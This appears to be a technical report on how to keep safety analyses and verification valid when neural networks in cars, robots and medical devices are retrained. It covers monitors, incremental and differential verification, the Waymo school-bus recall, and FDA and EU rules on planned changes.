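Every monitor trades missed hazards against false alarms. In the heading test, moving from the median to the 99.5th percentile avoided 713 misses but added 4,464 false alarms. That may be worthwhile if a false alarm only delays a flight and a miss lets an aircraft run onto the grass, but not if the fallback is itself dangerous. The artificial pancreas monitor's responses, for example, sometimes caused new hazards.

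The trade-off also depends on how often the network fails. Suppose a monitor catches 93 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of safe moments. If one moment in ten leads to a violation, about two thirds of the alarms are correct. If a better network reduces violations to one moment in a thousand, fewer than 2 per cent are correct. Retraining that improves the network can therefore make a good monitor look useless, and engineers may need to set a new alarm threshold even when the monitor's error rates have stayed the same.

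Alarms for harmless errors are the easiest to avoid. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) compares two ways to train a failure detector for TaxiNet. Labelling every image with a large estimation error as dangerous flagged many positions from which the aircraft would have taxied safely. Labelling images by the closed-loop outcome avoids these false alarms, but ties the detector to the network. For instance, the detector learned that some runway views were dangerous by day but safe at night, when the lit centreline helped TaxiNet estimate the aircraft's position. A retrained network might not use the lights, so the same views could be dangerous at night too.

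Some of the conflict is unavoidable. Wan and colleagues prove a limit for any monitor that cannot observe the true state directly. Take two situations that call for different safe decisions, and let δ measure how well the available observations distinguish them, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If a is the probability of permitting an unsafe action and b the probability of withholding a useful one, then

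a + b + δ ≥ 1

With δ = 0.9, a monitor that permits unsafe actions only 1 per cent of the time must withhold useful actions at least 9 per cent of the time. If the two situations look identical, it must withhold useful actions 99 per cent of the time. A better sensor can lower this minimum because it raises δ, but adjusting the threshold cannot.

### Monitors meant for more than one network

Several monitors from 2026 do not use the network's internals. They are for robots that handle objects, where a failure usually means a dropped part rather than a crash.

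*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that recognises which stage the robot has reached, whether it has failed and whether it has finished. The monitor uses only the camera images and the written task instruction, so it can watch robots with different control software. In trials where it could trigger a recovery, the robot completed 39 of 40 simulated sorting tasks and 35 of 40 real packing tasks. The researchers saw no false recovery triggers in these 80 trials, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be nearly 4 per cent per trial, even if the simulated and real trials count as equivalent. The monitor was worse at recognising failures than stages. With 52 labelled examples it identified the stage correctly 93 per cent of the time, but its average precision for failures was only 46 per cent, rising to 72 per cent with 100 examples.

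*ActProbe* (2026) takes the opposite approach and predicts failures from the robot's commands alone. It worked with several kinds of control network and predicted failures on tasks that were not in its training data, including picking tasks on a real robot. This is encouraging for retraining, but testing the monitor on new tasks does not show whether it would still work after the network is retrained. Retraining could change the hesitations and corrections that the monitor uses to predict failures.

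By contrast, the monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reads a network's internal activity. It separated failures from successes perfectly on one set of simulated tasks. On a real robot it scored 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.64 to 1.00 and a 13 per cent false alarm rate. The researchers tested whether the small number of robot attempts was limiting the monitor, and concluded that the difference between the simulated and real results came from how much of a failure the recordings captured. Retraining can change what a given pattern of internal activity means, so engineers would have to recheck such a monitor even if the new network behaved almost exactly like the old one.

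Statistical guarantees for a monitor also apply only to one network when they are based on that network's runs. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) gives upper bounds on how often a predictor misses failures or raises false alarms in new environments. These bounds are for a given control network, so a new network requires new data.

A monitor can also check whether an old safety argument still applies to the system. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a barrier certificate, a function of the system's state whose expected changes put an upper bound on the risk of reaching an unsafe state. The function is learned from the system's earlier behaviour, so it may no longer be valid if that behaviour changes. The monitor collects evidence against the certificate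 at each step, and its probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level however long it runs. In a test with a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model (a network that turns images and instructions into movements), adding the monitor and a fixed intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs. The checks took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step.

Cao and colleagues designed the monitor for changes in how the system moves. Retraining the controller also causes such changes, so the monitor should be able to detect when a certificate no longer fits the new network. An alarm would mean that the certificate has failed, which can happen well before the robot is in danger or only after it has entered an unsafe state.

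## Can the old network's proof be carried over instead?

A conformance check starts from scratch with each retrained network, even if further training changed the weights only slightly. An alternative is to keep the analysis of the old network and control how far the new network may differ from the old one. Engineers can reuse steps of the old proof, bound the difference between the two networks' outputs, or confine the weights to a region where a property holds.

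How much this helps depends on which property carries over to the new network. Much of the research is about preserving accuracy, or local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input don't change the network's answer. Neither makes a system safe in the closed loop. A locally robust network could still give the same badly wrong distance for every slightly altered version of an image.

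### Reusing the steps of an old proof

Many verification programs use branch and bound. The program calculates a cautious lower bound on a quantity that must not fall below zero. This bound can be negative even when the network is safe, because the program replaces the bent response of each ReLU unit with a looser shape that is easier to calculate with. If the bound is negative, the program picks one unit and considers two cases, one where the unit's input is negative and one where it isn't. In each case the unit's response is a straight line, so the bounds become tighter. The program keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a real counterexample.

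In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) store the splits as a tree and reuse them for the updated network. In their small example, the first bound for the old network is −7, and the proof takes four splits and nine bound calculations. The updated network has the same units with slightly different weights, so the program can start from the five final cases and calculate only five bounds. If it leaves out the splits that hardly helped, it needs only three.

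The program recalculates the bounds with the new weights, so the result is as strong as a fresh proof. An unsuitable tree wastes time but cannot make an unsafe network pass.

The IVAN tool was on average 2.4 times as fast as proving from scratch when checking the local robustness of image classifiers. It was 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, where the properties covered wide ranges of inputs. The largest gain cut a proof from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, but easy proofs became slightly slower.

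These averages come from networks whose weights the researchers had rounded to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which is a much gentler change than most retraining. When they instead changed every weight at random by 2 per cent, IVAN was still 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast as a fresh proof on five image classifiers, but at 10 per cent it was slower on four of the five. Ugare and colleagues consider even the 2 per cent change larger overall than what fine-tuning usually causes, so IVAN may well help after light further training, but they didn't test a retrained network. It would probably not help after training from new random weights, because a unit in the new network may do something quite different from the unit in the same place in the old one.

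Retraining can also break the property, and then engineers want a counterexample quickly. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that clearly outperforms IVAN when the property fails and does about as well when it holds.

### The limits of proof sharing

A second kind of reuse stores intermediate results instead of splits. The verification program starts with a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a box that contains every value the units could take. Suppose it has already proved that every point in some box at layer 2 leads to a correct answer. The program stores this box as a template. If a later question produces a box that fits inside the template, the program can stop at layer 2. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021), which introduced the idea,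 up to 95 per cent of questions matched a template.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that the benefit varies widely. They model the speed-up as

S = 1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L)

where L is the number of layers, k the layer with the template, ρ the share of questions that match, and c the cost of making and checking templates as a fraction of the original work. Take a network with seven layers, a template at layer 2 and a cost of 10 per cent. If 80 per cent of the questions match, verification is 1.9 times as fast. If none match, it is about 9 per cent slower.

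In tests, an existing template method made verification up to 1.91 times as fast on some networks and slowed it by up to 14 per cent on others. For a CIFAR-10 image classifier with ordinary training, none of the verification questions matched a template. The method did best on some of the networks trained for provable robustness.

This happens because a template has to allow for every unit whose possible inputs include both negative and positive values, in every question it covers. If different questions affect different units, a template wide enough for all of them becomes too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues built a tool that first tries 200 sample questions per image and switches templates off if too few match. This reduced the average slowdown in unsuitable cases from 10.1 to 1.6 per cent.

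The study covers many questions about one network, each concerning changes to a single image, so it doesn't measure what happens after retraining. A template at layer 2 remains valid if retraining changes only the first two layers, but the program must prove it again if any later layer changes. Earlier researchers transferred templates to rounded versions of a network, which differ only slightly from the original.

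### Bounding the difference between two networks

Differential verification compares the old and new networks directly, because calculating each network's output range separately and subtracting gives very poor bounds on the difference. Suppose a unit in the old network computes 2x and its counterpart in the new one computes 2.1x, for x between 0 and 10. The outputs range from 0 to 20 and from 0 to 21, so subtracting the ranges allows a difference anywhere between −20 and 21. The real difference is 0.1x, which lies between 0 and 1.

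The better way is to follow the difference through both networks at once. If x and x′ are the inputs to a layer in the old and new networks, and W and W′ are its weights, the difference after that layer is

W′x′ − Wx = W′(x′ − x) + (W′ − W)x

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the changed weights. Both are small when the networks are similar. *ReluDiff* (2020) developed this method, and *NeuroDiff* (2020) tightened the bounds by keeping formulas where ReluDiff used plain numbers.

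In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) improved the method further with a tool called VeryDiff. They tested it on networks from which they had removed some connections, some of which they then trained further. For collision-avoidance networks, VeryDiff proved that the outputs stayed within a set distance in 150 cases, compared with 121 for the best other tool. For networks that read handwritten digits, it succeeded in 352 cases, compared with 175. It was worse than the best general-purpose tool at finding counterexamples for the digit networks, and its speed advantage may shrink as the weights differ more.

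In the braking example, a small enough bound on the difference between the two networks' estimates would carry the old result over. Network A overestimates the distance on wet roads by at most 1 m, and the car tolerates an overestimate of 1.8 m. If a retrained network's estimate never differs from A's by more than 0.5 m, it overestimates by at most 1.5 m and is safe. The bound has to hold for every image the car could receive while its estimates stay within the tolerated error, including images from positions the car never reached with A.

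The same method would also reject some good updates. Network B reduces the largest overestimate on dry roads from 20 m to 5 m, so on at least one image its estimate is at least 15 m lower than A's. A one-sided limit would accept this improvement because it allows the new estimate to be lower than the old one by any amount, but only slightly higher. It would still correctly reject B on wet roads.

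For classifiers, the natural requirement is for both networks to choose the same category. This is usually impossible to prove over a wide range of inputs, because a tiny change can alter the choice near the border between two categories. Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the old network was confident. If it gives a category at least 90 per cent probability, that category's raw score leads every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. The new network makes the same choice if the bound on the difference between the two networks' scores shows that no other category can close this gap. On networks that classify particle collisions, VeryDiff proved this kind of agreement in 77 cases and a leading general tool in 18. But for three of the networks, the proofs were hardly useful, because both tools succeeded only where the old network was at least 99.99999 per cent confident.

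Agreement also preserves the old network's mistakes. If the old network classifies a cyclist as a road sign with high confidence, a proof of agreement guarantees that the new one does too.

Another option is to keep the old network in service and limit each departure from it. *Reference-Tail Trust* (Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) inserts learned changes into a frozen network and checks each result before releasing it. Every category must keep at least a fraction e^(−H) of the probability the old network gives it. With H = 0.1, a category that had 80 per cent must keep at least 72 per cent. If the check fails, the system uses the old network's answer. The check needs no correct labels and makes no assumption about the quality of the changes. In a test on a citation network, the researchers could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.51 per cent of answers turned from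 right to wrong. A run took 1.42 times as long as with the old network alone. The guarantee is relative to the old network, so it is only as good as that network's answers.

### Keeping the weights inside a certified region

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do the proof before the retraining. They look for a region of weights in which every possible network has the required property:

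1. Give each weight an interval around its present value.
2. For each example in a test set, calculate the worst result that any combination of weights within the intervals could produce.
3. Widen the intervals as far as possible while the worst-case accuracy stays above the required level.

Training may then use any data and any method, as long as the weights end up inside the region. The researchers enforce this with a projection. If weight wᵢ has the interval from Lᵢ to Uᵢ, the projection replaces it with

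min(max(wᵢ, Lᵢ), Uᵢ)

Suppose a weight is 0.50 and its interval runs from 0.45 to 0.60. If training moves the weight to 0.52, it stays there, but if training moves it to 0.70, the projection sets it back to 0.60. The projection takes almost no time, and the updated network needs no new proof.

The guarantee depends on a sample, so it needs a margin for sampling error. With 10,000 held-out examples, the certified accuracy must exceed the required accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points for 95 per cent confidence.

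In one experiment, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits, one pair after another. The method's average accuracy was competitive with that of established methods for preventing forgetting, which offer no guarantee. Learning two pairs of digits took 43 seconds, including 13 for calculating the region, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training. The researchers also certified updates to a classifier that detects hate speech from the output of large language models. They trained and certified only a single final layer and kept the language models frozen.

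The region can leave the network too little room to learn. In the hardest version of the digit test, where the network has to distinguish all the digits seen so far, the basic method reached only 20 per cent accuracy on the second pair. Accuracy rose to 73 per cent when the researchers used some data from the second pair in advance to decide which weights most needed freedom to change, and froze the other 82.5 per cent. Without such data, the best average was 39 per cent. Results varied a lot between runs. Deeper networks are harder still, because the worst-case calculation becomes looser with every layer, and the intervals for the early layers may shrink until those layers can hardly change.

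These experiments preserved accuracy on the old task, which is an average. Suppose the certificate guarantees 99 per cent accuracy and 5 per cent of the images show wet roads. All the permitted errors could be on images of wet roads, and the network would then be wrong on 20 per cent of those images.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of property open, so the method doesn't have to use accuracy. Engineers could count an error whenever an estimate exceeds the 1.8 m limit on a wet road, and set a separate maximum for each road condition. The region would then contain only networks that rarely break the perception contract on such images. A single calculation would serve as the conformance check for all of them, though nobody appears to have tried this.

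### Training that makes fewer new mistakes

Developers can also reduce negative flips, the cases that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong, without proving anything. When Ricci and colleagues add categories to a classifier, they raise the scores of the new categories during training and remove this advantage afterwards. To compensate, the network has to learn to separate the old categories more clearly. It also learns from the correct answers of two other networks, the old one and one trained normally on all the categories.

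This lowered the negative flip rates given earlier by about a third, to 9.26 per cent on CIFAR100 and 6.02 per cent on ImageNet. The training gives no control over which flips remain, so it could remove many harmless flips and leave one that makes a car brake too late.

### How the approaches compare

The table sets these approaches beside a network-independent description, which engineers keep while they repeat the conformance check.

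| Approach | What it preserves | Size of change | Work after an update | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental verification | The property in the old proof | Small for a useful speed-up | A shorter proof | As strong as a fresh proof |
| Differential verification | Agreement with the old network | Small | A proof about both networks | Proof for the inputs examined |
| Certified weight region | So far, average accuracy | Only within the region | Moving weights back into their intervals | Covers every network in the region, apart from sampling error |
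| Training against negative flips | Most of the old correct answers | Large, including new categories | Extra training | None |
| Network-independent description | The system's safety requirement | Any, if the output keeps its meaning | A full conformance check | Proof for small control networks, test results for camera networks |

A network-independent description allows the largest changes to the network while still providing a guarantee, but it requires the most work after each update. Engineers can also use it to identify which property is worth preserving. Without the 1.8 m limit, they could prove that a new network's estimates stay within 0.5 m of the old one's and still not know whether the car stops in time.

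### Making the conformance check cheaper

The approaches therefore work best together. The envelope for a control network gives the property to prove, and an incremental proof could prove it faster for each new version. The slowest check of a collision-avoidance network described earlier took about five and a half hours. If IVAN's average speed-up for ACAS Xu carried over, repeating that check would take under an hour and a half. This estimate is rough because that check also listed every region with a counterexample, which IVAN doesn't do.

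A single check can also consist of many similar questions. The Mosaic procedure needed about 19,000 for one aircraft network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes how a program can reuse what it learned from one question to answer the next, as long as the network stays the same. Engineers could use this method within each check, and IVAN from one version of the network to the next.

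Differential verification could make some new proofs unnecessary. Suppose that in one part of the input space the envelope requires a car to brake with a value of at least 22, and the old network always gave at least 40. If differential verification shows that the new network's output differs by no more than 10 there, the new network gives at least 30 and needs no separate proof for that part. The program would have to examine only the parts where the old network's output was close to the envelope's limit.

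For camera networks, engineers can't prove conformance, but they can use the same reasoning to reduce testing. Network A overestimates by at most 1 m on wet roads, so a new network can exceed the 1.8 m limit only on images where its estimate is more than 0.8 m higher than A's. Engineers can run both networks on unlabelled recordings and measure the true distance only for those images. This works only if A overestimates by at most 1 m on every recorded image and the recordings include the positions that the car reaches with the new network in control.

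## Which changes still require new analysis?

A network-independent description leaves out the network but depends on the rest of the system. In the braking example, the largest overestimate that the car tolerates is

trigger distance − speed × delay − speed² / (2 × deceleration) − required gap

This limit stays at 1.8 m on a wet road after retraining, but other engineering work can change any of the five quantities. In each row below, one thing changes and the rest stay the same.

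| What differs | Case | Largest tolerable overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Wet, level road | 1.8 m |
| Controller | Engineers lower the trigger distance from 80 to 75 m to avoid needless early braking | −3.2 m |
| Vehicle dynamics | Worn brakes reduce the deceleration from 3 to 2.9 m/s² | −0.5 m |
| Sensor timing | A new camera adds 0.1 seconds to the delay | −0.2 m |
| Operational design domain | The manufacturer allows driving on snow, where the car decelerates at 2 m/s² | −31.5 m |
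| A condition left out of the model | The wet road slopes down by 5 per cent | −11.2 m |

A negative limit means the car stops too close to the obstacle even if every estimate is correct. Small changes have large effects here because the braking distance is much longer than the limit. Brakes that are 3 per cent weaker add 2.3 m to the stopping distance, which is more than the whole tolerance.

If the engineers raise the trigger distance to 85 m, the limit rises to 6.8 m. Network B, which overestimates by up to 3 m on wet roads, then becomes safe without retraining.

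### Which parts to repeat

If a change turns the set of hazardous combinations K into a new set K′, the old description D is still usable if it contains all of K′. Engineers who had cautiously set the wet-road limit at 0.5 m could keep it until the deceleration fell to about 2.94 m/s². Below that, they would have to derive a new limit.

The engineers may not have to test the network again. If the limit rises, a network that passed before still passes. If it falls from 1.8 to 1.2 m, network A still passes because its largest overestimate is 1 m. The engineers can see this from the old test records if they stored the errors and not just whether the network passed. They need new tests when the change takes the car into positions or conditions that the old images don't cover, such as driving on snow.

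If a new camera lens doesn't change the delay, it doesn't change K either, but the same weights may make different errors on the new images. The engineers can keep the description and must repeat the conformance check, as they would after retraining.

The slope is the most awkward case because nothing about the car changed to prompt the engineers to review the 1.8 m limit. That limit was wrong from the start for any downhill road, and the engineers might only find out from near-collisions on hills.

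### New classes and neighbouring components

A new network may also report something that the old one could not. The MLCSHE search described earlier gave each invented obstacle one of two labels, pedestrian or vehicle. If a new detector adds the label "cyclist", the search results contain no combination with a cyclist. Even if the new detector is better in every way, the modules that predict movements and plan the path now receive an input that nobody has examined. The engineers have to extend the search to include cyclists before they can use its results for this detector.

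Other learned components can also invalidate a hazard description. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems from different suppliers. System A estimates a patient's risk before an operation. System B uses this estimate when recommending a dose of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients afterwards and raises the alarm sooner for those A rated high-risk. System D allocates beds, partly based on C's output.

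The supplier of A then recalibrates it on newer data, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose "high-risk" means a risk above 10 per cent, and the update lowers one patient's estimate from 12 to 8 per cent. The patient is now rated low-risk, so C waits longer before it raises the alarm. C's designers chose its alarm thresholds for the patients whom the old version of A rated as low-risk, so C may now perform worse, even though C is unchanged and A's new estimate may well be more accurate.

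A hazard description is independent only of the networks whose outputs it leaves open. If it treats A as the learned component and includes B, C and D in the rest of the system, it remains valid after the update to A, and a conformance check on A's new scores could reveal the problem. Retraining C would require new analysis because it changes which of A's outputs are dangerous.

### Driving systems without an interface

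All of this assumes that engineers can read the network's outputs at some point between perception and control. An end-to-end driving program may contain no number for the distance to the obstacle, so engineers would have nothing to compare with the 1.8 m limit. Some of these programs also output a list of detected objects, but a correct list doesn't prove that the network used it to choose its commands.

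Engineers can still describe the hazard in terms of actions. If the brakes respond 0.5 seconds after the command, the same calculation gives the distance at which the command must come:

wet: 66.7 + 10 + 1.5 = 78.2 m

dry: 40 + 10 + 1.5 = 51.5 m

A network that has not commanded braking by then violates the requirement, whether it missed the obstacle, misjudged the distance or mistook a wet road for a dry one. The rule is a simple control envelope, and it still applies after the network is retrained. An STPA analyst would list the late command as an unsafe control action.

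The conformance check becomes harder, though. Engineers can judge a distance estimate from the true distance alone, but to judge a command they need the speed, the road surface, and the position and movement of everything nearby. Failures are also harder to repair, because engineers can't tell from a late command which part of the network's perception was at fault.

A shield, which replaces forbidden actions while the system is running, has a similar difficulty because it needs distances and speeds as inputs. The highway networks that never crashed with a shield drove in a simulator that supplied these values, but a real car would need radar or a second perception program. If that program is a trained network, it needs its own error limits and conformance check, so the shield reintroduces the interface that the end-to-end design removed.

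*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda by 14 researchers, recommends designing systems to avoid the problem. Large networks would help build an explicit model of the scene, with objects, positions and relationships, but would not control the vehicle directly. Other software would reason about this model, and engineers could test and verify that software separately. For learned controllers, the researchers recommend a monitor that can switch to a simpler controller with a safety proof. Such a car might not drive as well as an end-to-end one, and a manufacturer that has already chosen the end-to-end design can only use action-level rules.

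### Recording what depends on what

An engineer who orders different tyres may not know that a limit for a camera network depends on the old tyres' braking figures. An assurance case, the structured argument that a system is safe, can prevent this if it links each piece of evidence to its assumptions. For the braking car, the links would look like this.

| Evidence | Depends on | After retraining |
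|---|---|---|
| Measured deceleration | Brakes, tyres, load, road surface | Keep |
| Limits of 28.5 m and 1.8 m | Measured deceleration, speed, delay, trigger distance, required gap | Keep |
| Record of network A's errors | A's weights, camera, test images, definition of distance | Replace |
| Claim that the car is safe | The limits and the record of errors | Withdraw until the new network passes |

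New tyres would invalidate the measured deceleration, as well as the limits and the safety claim that depend on it. The record of A's errors would still be valid.

The research agenda proposes writing such assumptions into a contract for each learned component. The contract would state the required sensor quality, the longest permitted delay, the conditions of use and the requirements the outputs should meet. If an assumption fails during operation, the component should report its output as unknown or degraded. In the braking example, the network would do this when camera images arrive too late, and the car could then slow down.

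The researchers also want engineers to keep these contracts as versioned documents, updated along with the network, its training data and operational evidence. That is sensible record-keeping, but it can undermine reuse. If engineers relax a limit whenever a new network fails to meet it, the limit no longer protects anything. The limits should change only when the rest of the system or the safety requirement does, and each network's performance belongs in a separate record.

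*Adaptive Domain Models* (Haynes, 2026) goes further and proposes tying the evidence to the weights. A system would accept a new version only if it came with its evidence, and would check that the evidence belongs to the version being installed. Old evidence would count only while its premises still hold. This is one company's design and its experiments are still only planned, so it shows what such a mechanism could look like but not how well it works.

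### The Waymo school-bus recall

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. The vehicles could stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drive on before the lights stopped flashing. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

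The software had long included a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo, this feature caused the fault only after a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed "the method for predicting the intended behavior of other agents". With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

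The Waymo recall shows how a change to one component can make an existing feature elsewhere in the system dangerous. It is not evidence that retraining caused harm, because Waymo did not mention retraining or say whether the changed method was a trained network.

If the feature itself had not changed, the combination of a stopped school bus and a prediction that the car was blocking it was probably already hazardous before August. The earlier software apparently never made that prediction in this situation, or made it too rarely for anyone to notice. Engineers could have looked for the combination by feeding invented predictions into the rest of the software, much as MLCSHE feeds in invented boxes, and then checked each new prediction method against it. It is unclear from the recall report whether Waymo ran such tests.

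Waymo responded by changing the software so that the need to clear the way no longer overrides the duty to wait for the bus. The same update included other improvements around school buses. The new priority should prevent this mistake whichever prediction method the car uses, so it is a better safeguard than correcting the predictions alone. But it also changes the system around the predictor, so engineers have to reconsider other situations, such as an ambulance stuck behind a car waiting for a school bus.

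The company noticed the first known case on 22 September, decided on the update on 30 October and installed it in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more violations in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. The Washington Times (2025) reported at least three after the rollout. The rollout took 12 days, which may explain part of the difference.

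The best-documented later case had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. The board had not yet determined the probable cause.

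Here the wrong input came from a person. A hazard description that covers only road conditions and the networks' outputs would leave out that input, just as the braking example left out the slope. Engineers could treat the assistant as another component that can be wrong, and examine what the car does when the assistant's answer contradicts the car's own cameras.

On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator found most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when the update was complete. The article gives totals of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. These totals don't show how many violations followed the update, because the regulator had already cited 19 incidents in Austin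 in an email to Waymo on 24 November 2025 (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, although schools close for the summer and not every violation leads to a citation. The investigation is meant to establish what caused the later violations, which could be an incomplete repair, other faults or human answers like the one in January.

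### Change plans for medical devices

American car makers can install an update first and recall it later if it proves defective. Makers of medical devices often need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. A December 2022 law lets them get permission for future changes through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on such plans for devices with AI. The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers have to follow a plan once the FDA authorises it.

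In the December 2024 edition of the guidance, the FDA asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for making and testing them, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together

Retraining on new data of the same kind is a standard example. The manufacturer retrains the network and runs the tests in the protocol. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. If it fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the cause, the manufacturer must record the failure and keep the change out of the device.

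This comes close to a reusable hazard analysis with a conformance check, since the agency reviews the risks and the criteria for passing once, and the manufacturer tests each new network against them. The agency also expects the manufacturer, where applicable, to test the entire device after each change, including any hardware that the software drives.

The manufacturer also has to compare the new version with both the original device and the version just before it. Suppose a patient monitor originally detects 95 per cent of emergencies, and the plan allows a loss of 2 percentage points. If the manufacturer compared each version only with its predecessor, five updates that each lost 1.5 points would all pass, and the monitor would end up detecting 87.5 per cent. The second update would fail a comparison with the original, because the total loss would then be 3 points.

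The pass marks in the agency's examples are mostly overall rates, such as the share of emergencies detected, which can hide negative flips. The structure of a plan allows a manufacturer to add criteria from a hazard description, such as the rules for the artificial pancreas. The agency also asks for test data that represent the relevant groups of patients, which helps, but only with groups that somebody has thought of.

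The examples of changes outside a plan resemble the engineering changes above:

| Device | Change that needs a new application | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software | Images from a heat-sensing camera | Input to the network |
| Feeding tube software | Detecting a collapsed lung as well | Output of the network |
| Skin lesion software | Use by patients as well as clinicians | Who acts on the output |
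| Cancer imaging system | A group of patients outside the intended use | Conditions of use |
| Ventilator software | A different standard for judging the correct answer | The conformance check |

In the ventilator case, the plan already covered the retraining, but the manufacturer could not use the agreed standard to judge the results, so the permission no longer applied. The skin lesion software needed no new application for new phone cameras because they met the minimum specifications in its plan.

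A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals, or software that updates itself. For automatic updates, the agency suggests clear limits on what may change. One hazard description could then cover many networks, but each network would need its own check.

Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier one. The statute, as published by govinfo, allows manufacturers to compare a new device only with the version of the earlier device that the agency cleared or approved before any changes under the plan. A series of retrained versions therefore can't gradually change the standard for new devices.

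### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

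The Act is in force, but most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Under an amendment made in July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 96, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification. According to CERRE, the Commission was still preparing them in June 2026.

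A provider could therefore plan for retraining, attach a hazard description and promise a conformance check for each new network. The definition of a substantial modification allows for this but doesn't specify which tests would be enough. CERRE treats even routine retraining on fresh data of the same kind as an unclear case, because it may change how well the system performs for different groups of people. It also points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broader assessment takes more work at the start, but fewer updates will then need a new one.

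In the hospital example, the supplier of system A had declared its update in advance, so the update would probably not be a substantial modification. Yet it may make system C, from another supplier, less reliable. Judging each product separately misses this hazard because it arises from how the two interact. The suppliers could reduce the problem by agreeing to define "high-risk" as a measured probability and testing every update of A against that definition. C's supplier would still have to check C's thresholds when the mix of patients in each class changes.

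### Cars and aircraft

The AI Act mostly does not apply directly to cars and aircraft. According to the recitals to the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, the laws that cover these products will adopt corresponding requirements in due course. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the EU's aviation and machinery regulations among those the Omnibus changes.

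For cars, the main guidance on hazards of this kind comes from voluntary standards. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with harm that occurs although no part has broken, for example because a camera system performs poorly in glare. Engineers identify hazardous vehicle behaviour, then look for the conditions that trigger it. Behaviour such as braking too late is hazardous whichever network the car uses, but the triggering conditions depend on the particular network's weaknesses, so engineers have to review them after retraining. The standard's structure therefore suits a reusable hazard analysis, but a conformance check would have to cover both old and new triggering conditions.

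ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. As a publicly available specification, it is less settled than a full ISO standard. It connects the vehicle's safety requirements to requirements for its AI components and their data. A limit on overestimates would be a natural way to make that connection.

Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, developers must produce a safety case but have considerable freedom in how they argue it. They could present a hazard description and the test of the current network as separate parts of the argument. The safety case has to stay up to date, so a retrained network needs new evidence. Developers would also still have to convince an assessor that the hazard description is complete.

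The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach to machine learning in a concept paper, whose second edition appeared in 2024. The concept paper is guidance, not law. EASA published a formal proposal for consultation in November 2025. Under the concept paper, developers pass requirements down from the aircraft system to the learned component, define the component's operational design domain, and verify the trained network against both. This closely matches the division between a hazard description and a conformance check.

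The concept paper covers networks that developers train before approval and then freeze, so a retrained network counts as a design change. European aviation law classifies design changes as minor or major according to their effect on airworthiness. A reusable hazard description could help a manufacturer show that a retrained network has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, but the manufacturer would still have to justify classifying each change as minor.
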